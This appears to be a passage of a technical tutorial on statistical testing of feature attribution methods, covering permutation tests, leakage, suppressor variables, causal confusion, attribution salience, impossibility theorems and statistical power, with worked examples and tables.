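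The same approach works for relationships between continuous quantities. To test whether two scores rise and fall together, the analyst can compute one correlation per response instead of pooling all the tokens. If the correlation is positive in 18 of 20 independent responses, the one-sided p-value is 0.0002, the probability of getting at least 18 heads in 20 fair coin tosses.

The right unit to shuffle may be larger than a single response, because answers to the same question resemble one another, as do questions written from the same template. If the label belongs to the question, the analyst should shuffle labels across questions rather than responses. Correlation between features does not require a larger unit, because shuffling labels keeps each example's features together and so preserves the correlation.

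### Leakage into the null

Leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data enters an earlier step, such as choosing features or training a probe. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a null distribution built in the same pipeline can share the pipeline's leakage and selection rule. A shared selection rule is useful if every null run repeats it, but shared leakage can make the comparison with the null misleading.

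Suppose an analyst tests the probe for correct answers by shuffling labels among whole responses, but divides individual tokens between training and test data. The probe can learn a response's shuffled label from its training tokens and apply it to its test tokens, so null accuracy may be close to 90 percent instead of 50. This would make a real signal hard to detect, but the analyst could at least see from the high null accuracy that something is wrong. If the analyst shuffles the labels of individual tokens instead, identifying the response no longer helps, and null accuracy falls to about 50 percent. The leak still raises accuracy on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones, so the result looks highly significant.

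Permutation tests cannot detect some kinds of leakage. If a language model's training data included the test reviews and their ratings, the model may have memorized them. Shuffled ratings do not match the memorized ones, so scores on shuffled ratings fall to chance while the real score stays high. The resulting low p-value is valid evidence of a link between the model's activations and the ratings, but that link may come from memorization rather than a representation of sentiment.

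Leakage can also enter through the measure of success. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe an example from their group's reanalysis of a study that reconstructed images from brain activity. A decoder used the brain activity to predict each image's features in CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and the method built an image to match those predictions. Comparing the reconstructions with the candidate images on the same CLIP features identified the right image from a pair about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing pixels gave a result near chance.

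Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the negative control through the whole procedure, including the selection rule, on independent data. For a language model, this means texts outside its training data, such as those written after training ended. For a probe, it means responses to new questions, and for a reconstructed image, a measure that the method did not optimize.

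## What a significant or non-significant result leaves unsettled

A correct p-value can support a narrower claim than readers assume. People take a significant importance score as evidence that the model uses the feature, that the feature is associated with the outcome, or that the feature causes the outcome. These are separate claims. For example, a model can use a feature that has no association with the outcome.

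### Suppressor variables

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two measurements. The outcome y is a signal z, which is either −1 or 1. The first measurement, x₁ = z + d, is the signal plus a disturbance d. The second, x₂ = d, is the disturbance alone. The signal and the disturbance are independent, so x₂ alone gives no information about y. But the model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly, because the disturbance cancels out.

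Shuffling x₂ replaces d with the disturbance d′ from another example. The prediction becomes z + d − d′, and the average squared error rises from zero to twice the variance of d. With enough examples, no shuffle will match the original error, and x₂ will get the smallest possible p-value.

The feature x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 0.3, either the signal is 1 and the disturbance is −0.7, or the signal is −1 and the disturbance is 1.3, and the value of x₂ distinguishes the two cases. A conditional resampling test therefore also gives a significant result for x₂. This is correct, because the test's null hypothesis, that x₂ adds no information beyond x₁, is false.

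Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age can then get a high attribution score even though the disease is equally common among young and old. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

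Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Deletion tests don't detect the problem, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a significant score only to features associated with the outcome. The Pattern method meets this requirement in this example. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is z, so x₂ scores zero.

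This requirement suits a search for disease markers, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance. An engineer who removed the second sensor because of its zero score would ruin the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it.

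A permutation test can also find a feature significant when it carries no information about the outcome, even in combination with other features. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that subtracts one feature from another identical one, both unrelated to the outcome, so its prediction is always zero. If the features and the outcome each have a variance of 1, shuffling one feature raises the squared error from 1 to 3. In their simulation, a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical useless features, and permutation importance rated both as relevant.

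Running several tests helps to tell these cases apart. With plenty of data and an accurate conditional model, the results would be:

| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional resampling | Association with the outcome on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suppressor, such as x₂ | Significant | Significant | No |
| One of two useless copies that cancel out in the model | Significant | Not significant | No |
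| A copy of a useful feature, which the model ignores | Not significant | Not significant | Yes |
| A useful feature with no substitute | Significant | Significant | Usually |

Some attribution methods assign importance to a feature that the model does not use. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), such a feature had a conditional importance of 1.28 because it was correlated with a feature that the model did use. Its marginal importance, which does not account for the correlation, was zero. A significant conditional Shapley value is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature.

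### Association and cause

None of the tests in the table can identify a cause. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a test for diabetes in which patients have eaten breakfast against their doctor's advice:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient's glucose is 130. If the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the probability of diabetes is over 99 percent. If the patient ate 100 grams, it is below 0.1 percent, because the meal explains the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrates therefore seem to show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

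Glucose is different because it is associated with diabetes on its own, but it is an effect of the disease, not a cause. Skipping a 60-gram breakfast would lower the reading by 24. A model that used only glucose would make a more favorable prediction, although the patient would be just as likely to have diabetes.

Shuffling or editing a column also differs from changing the quantity it records. In the two-sensor example, a stronger disturbance would raise x₁ and x₂ equally and leave the prediction unchanged. Editing x₂ alone changes the prediction but creates a pair of readings that the sensors would not produce together.

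Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other features as if someone had intervened to set their values. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 gives no information about what caused it, so carbohydrates get no credit. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, which generally can't be learned from data alone.

### The watermark study

Even the claim that a feature is important to the model needs care when the feature is easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the images. In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did. The last version had no watermarks. The networks' AUROC scores show what they learned:

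| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Networks trained on confounded images did much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so they had relied on the watermark. Attribution maps should reveal this reliance. Clark and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two forms of LRP and Deconvolution, which is related to Guided Backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average importance over the whole image.

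This ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2 to 3 percent. An edge detector that doesn't use the network also highlighted the watermark.

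Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the brightness code inverted, so that dark pixels had high values but the image content stayed the same. Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. They conclude that salience, meaning how much a structure stands out, affects the scores more than what the network learned does.

Some of the importance that networks trained without the watermark gave it may be deserved, because it lowered their accuracy. Balanced training could also teach a network to use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. The study used absolute values of the scores, which hide whether the watermark counted toward "dog" or "cat". Signed scores might have separated the networks better. The study also used only one kind of network and default settings. Still, a user has almost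 no way to tell from one of these unsigned maps whether a network relies on the watermark.

The difference between confounded and balanced training was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶) but tiny. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, an analyst who compared one map from each kind of network and picked the one with the higher ratio as confounded would be right only about 58 to 60 percent of the time.

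An earlier study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022), found more mixed results. Zhou and colleagues gave bird photographs random labels and then added an artifact, such as a watermark or blurring, to one class. An accurate network had to rely on the artifact, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the affected area. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution there when the area covered 40 percent of the image. Its scores for watermarks rose with the size of the lettering, which fits the salience explanation. But they also rose as the network became more accurate during training, which salience cannot explain, because the images stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check that the attribution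 method finds it.

### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that better estimation cannot remove. They consider an analyst who uses only the attribution to infer how a model's output responds when one feature changes within a chosen range around its current value. The analyst might have to choose between a null hypothesis that the output stays the same and an alternative that it changes by at least a certain amount.

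Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Specificity is the probability of not rejecting it when it is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. An analyst who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which sum to 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better:

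sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the model's average output for a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose its current value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The following models follow straight lines between the listed points:

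| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.5 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Output rises |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Output falls |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to a small increase, while models A and D respond identically but have different scores. The scores contain no sampling error, so a small p-value would not resolve these mismatches. It could show that a score of 1 is higher than the scores of random networks, but not whether A, B or C produced it.

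The theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to contain such functions, including ordinary neural networks of reasonable size, provided the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to the gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the gradient measures the slope at the current value and need not be complete.

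Worst-case results don't show how often SHAP fails on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 percent of these models. Their statement omits a condition on the baseline. The result holds if the baseline values average zero, but with n = 2 and a baseline of 0.9, the sign is wrong for less than 1 percent of the models.

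Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image features were single pixels, and few users need to know the effect of one pixel.

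### Querying the model directly

An analyst with a specific question can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the question is whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. Any such change would also show at nearby values, so five queries, at increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, are enough to detect it. They cannot give a false alarm if the output is constant.

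The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would give perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90 percent. This estimate allows for any response within the slope limit. An analyst who has a copy of the watermark can compare the output with and without it using two queries per photograph. In their own experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues established the correct answer for each feature from 20 altered inputs.

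A direct query can test only an artifact that someone already suspects, and Zhou and colleagues note that developers can rarely anticipate every artifact. Attribution can help find candidates, provided a separate test then checks them. The result of a direct query also describes only how the model behaves under the particular change tested.

### Why a real effect can be non-significant

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or only that the test was unlikely to detect one. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and the smallest possible p-value is a poor guide to it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), an evaluation of AI code review with eight test cases, initially confused the two and then corrected the mistake. Keeping or reversing the sign of each case's result gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008,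 well below the 0.05 threshold. But if one system wins some cases and ties the rest, it must win at least six of the eight to reach significance. A system that wins each case with probability 0.6 and otherwise ties has only a 32 percent chance of doing so. Twelve cases would raise that chance above 80 percent.

For larger samples, an approximate formula gives the number of examples needed in each of two groups:

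n = 2 × (2.486 / e)²

Here e is the difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The constant is for a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80 percent power, and *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses it for a permutation test. If a word's attribution is half a standard deviation higher in positive texts than in negative ones, the analyst needs about 50 texts of each kind to detect the difference. With 20 of each, the test would miss it more than half the time. Running more shuffles does not make up for a shortage of texts, but the test does need enough shuffles for a significant result to be possible.

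The formula assumes independent examples. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) instead estimates power by simulation, because its data came from only 12 groups with related observations. An analyst can do the same for attributions:

1. Add an effect of known size to data that otherwise match the real study.
2. Run the complete analysis, including any retraining and correction for multiple tests.
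3. Repeat this many times and record how often the result is significant.
4. Try larger effects until the share reaches 80 percent.

Power calculations are less useful when they assume the effect just observed. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), a study of shipping, reports a permutation p-value of 0.10 and calculates that its test would detect an effect of the observed size about one time in three. This calculation adds almost nothing to the p-value, because a two-sided p-value of 0.10 nearly always corresponds to a power of a little over one third. The study more usefully reports that one version of the test needed an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to reach 80 percent power. The estimate was 0.206, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

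If a network has failed to learn a relationship, a non-significant importance score is not evidence that the relationship is absent from the data. In the simulations in *ChaosMining* (2024), attribution methods found the predictive features more reliably when the network itself predicted well. A test can also miss a claimed effect when the null keeps part of that effect or when the network has redundant pathways.

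### Correlated features that hide each other

Correlation between features is a common reason for missing a real effect. If income and spending have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of income's coefficient in a linear regression is 3.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation. Matching the original precision takes about ten times as many borrowers. *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022) points out that no conditional test can distinguish nearly identical features, and that testing them as a group gains power but cannot show which one matters.

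A fixed model may rely on only one of several correlated features. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome depended on x₄, a noisy copy of x₃. Permutation importance did not identify x₃ as important, presumably because the model relied mainly on x₄. This result describes the model correctly, but x₃ was still associated with the outcome.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if a ranking must put one of two correlated features ahead of the other, it cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. Suppose income and spending are correlated, and one model relies on income while an equally good one relies on spending. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and spending first for the other, but a stable ranking would give the same order for both. The analyst must therefore accept an unstable order, an unfaithful one or a tie.

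### Effect size and power beside the p-value

A confidence interval separates a small effect from an uncertain one. Suppose four analysts each measure how much removing a feature lowers a model's accuracy, and a loss of less than one percentage point would not matter in practice:

| Loss of accuracy, points | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | < 0.001 | The feature matters |
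| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.003 | The effect is real but too small to matter |
| 5.0 | −2.0 to 12.0 | 0.16 | The effect could be large or absent |
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.62 | Any loss is probably too small to matter |

Both results are non-significant, but the analyst with the wide interval needs more data, while the one with the narrow interval can reasonably drop the feature.

The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is useful to know before it starts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same n questions, with a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80 percent power:

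smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(share of questions that only one system answers correctly / n)

If removing a feature changes whether the answer is correct for 20 percent of 200 questions, a paired two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power to detect a change in accuracy of about 8.9 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence against a loss of three points.

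Low power also distorts the significant results. If the true effect equals one standard error, a two-sided test at 0.05 detects it only about 17 percent of the time. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is about twice the size of the true effect or larger, and a few have the wrong sign.

Analysts can guard against overreading a p-value by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to support the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this where few permutations are possible, treating the effect size as the main finding and the permutation test as supporting evidence.
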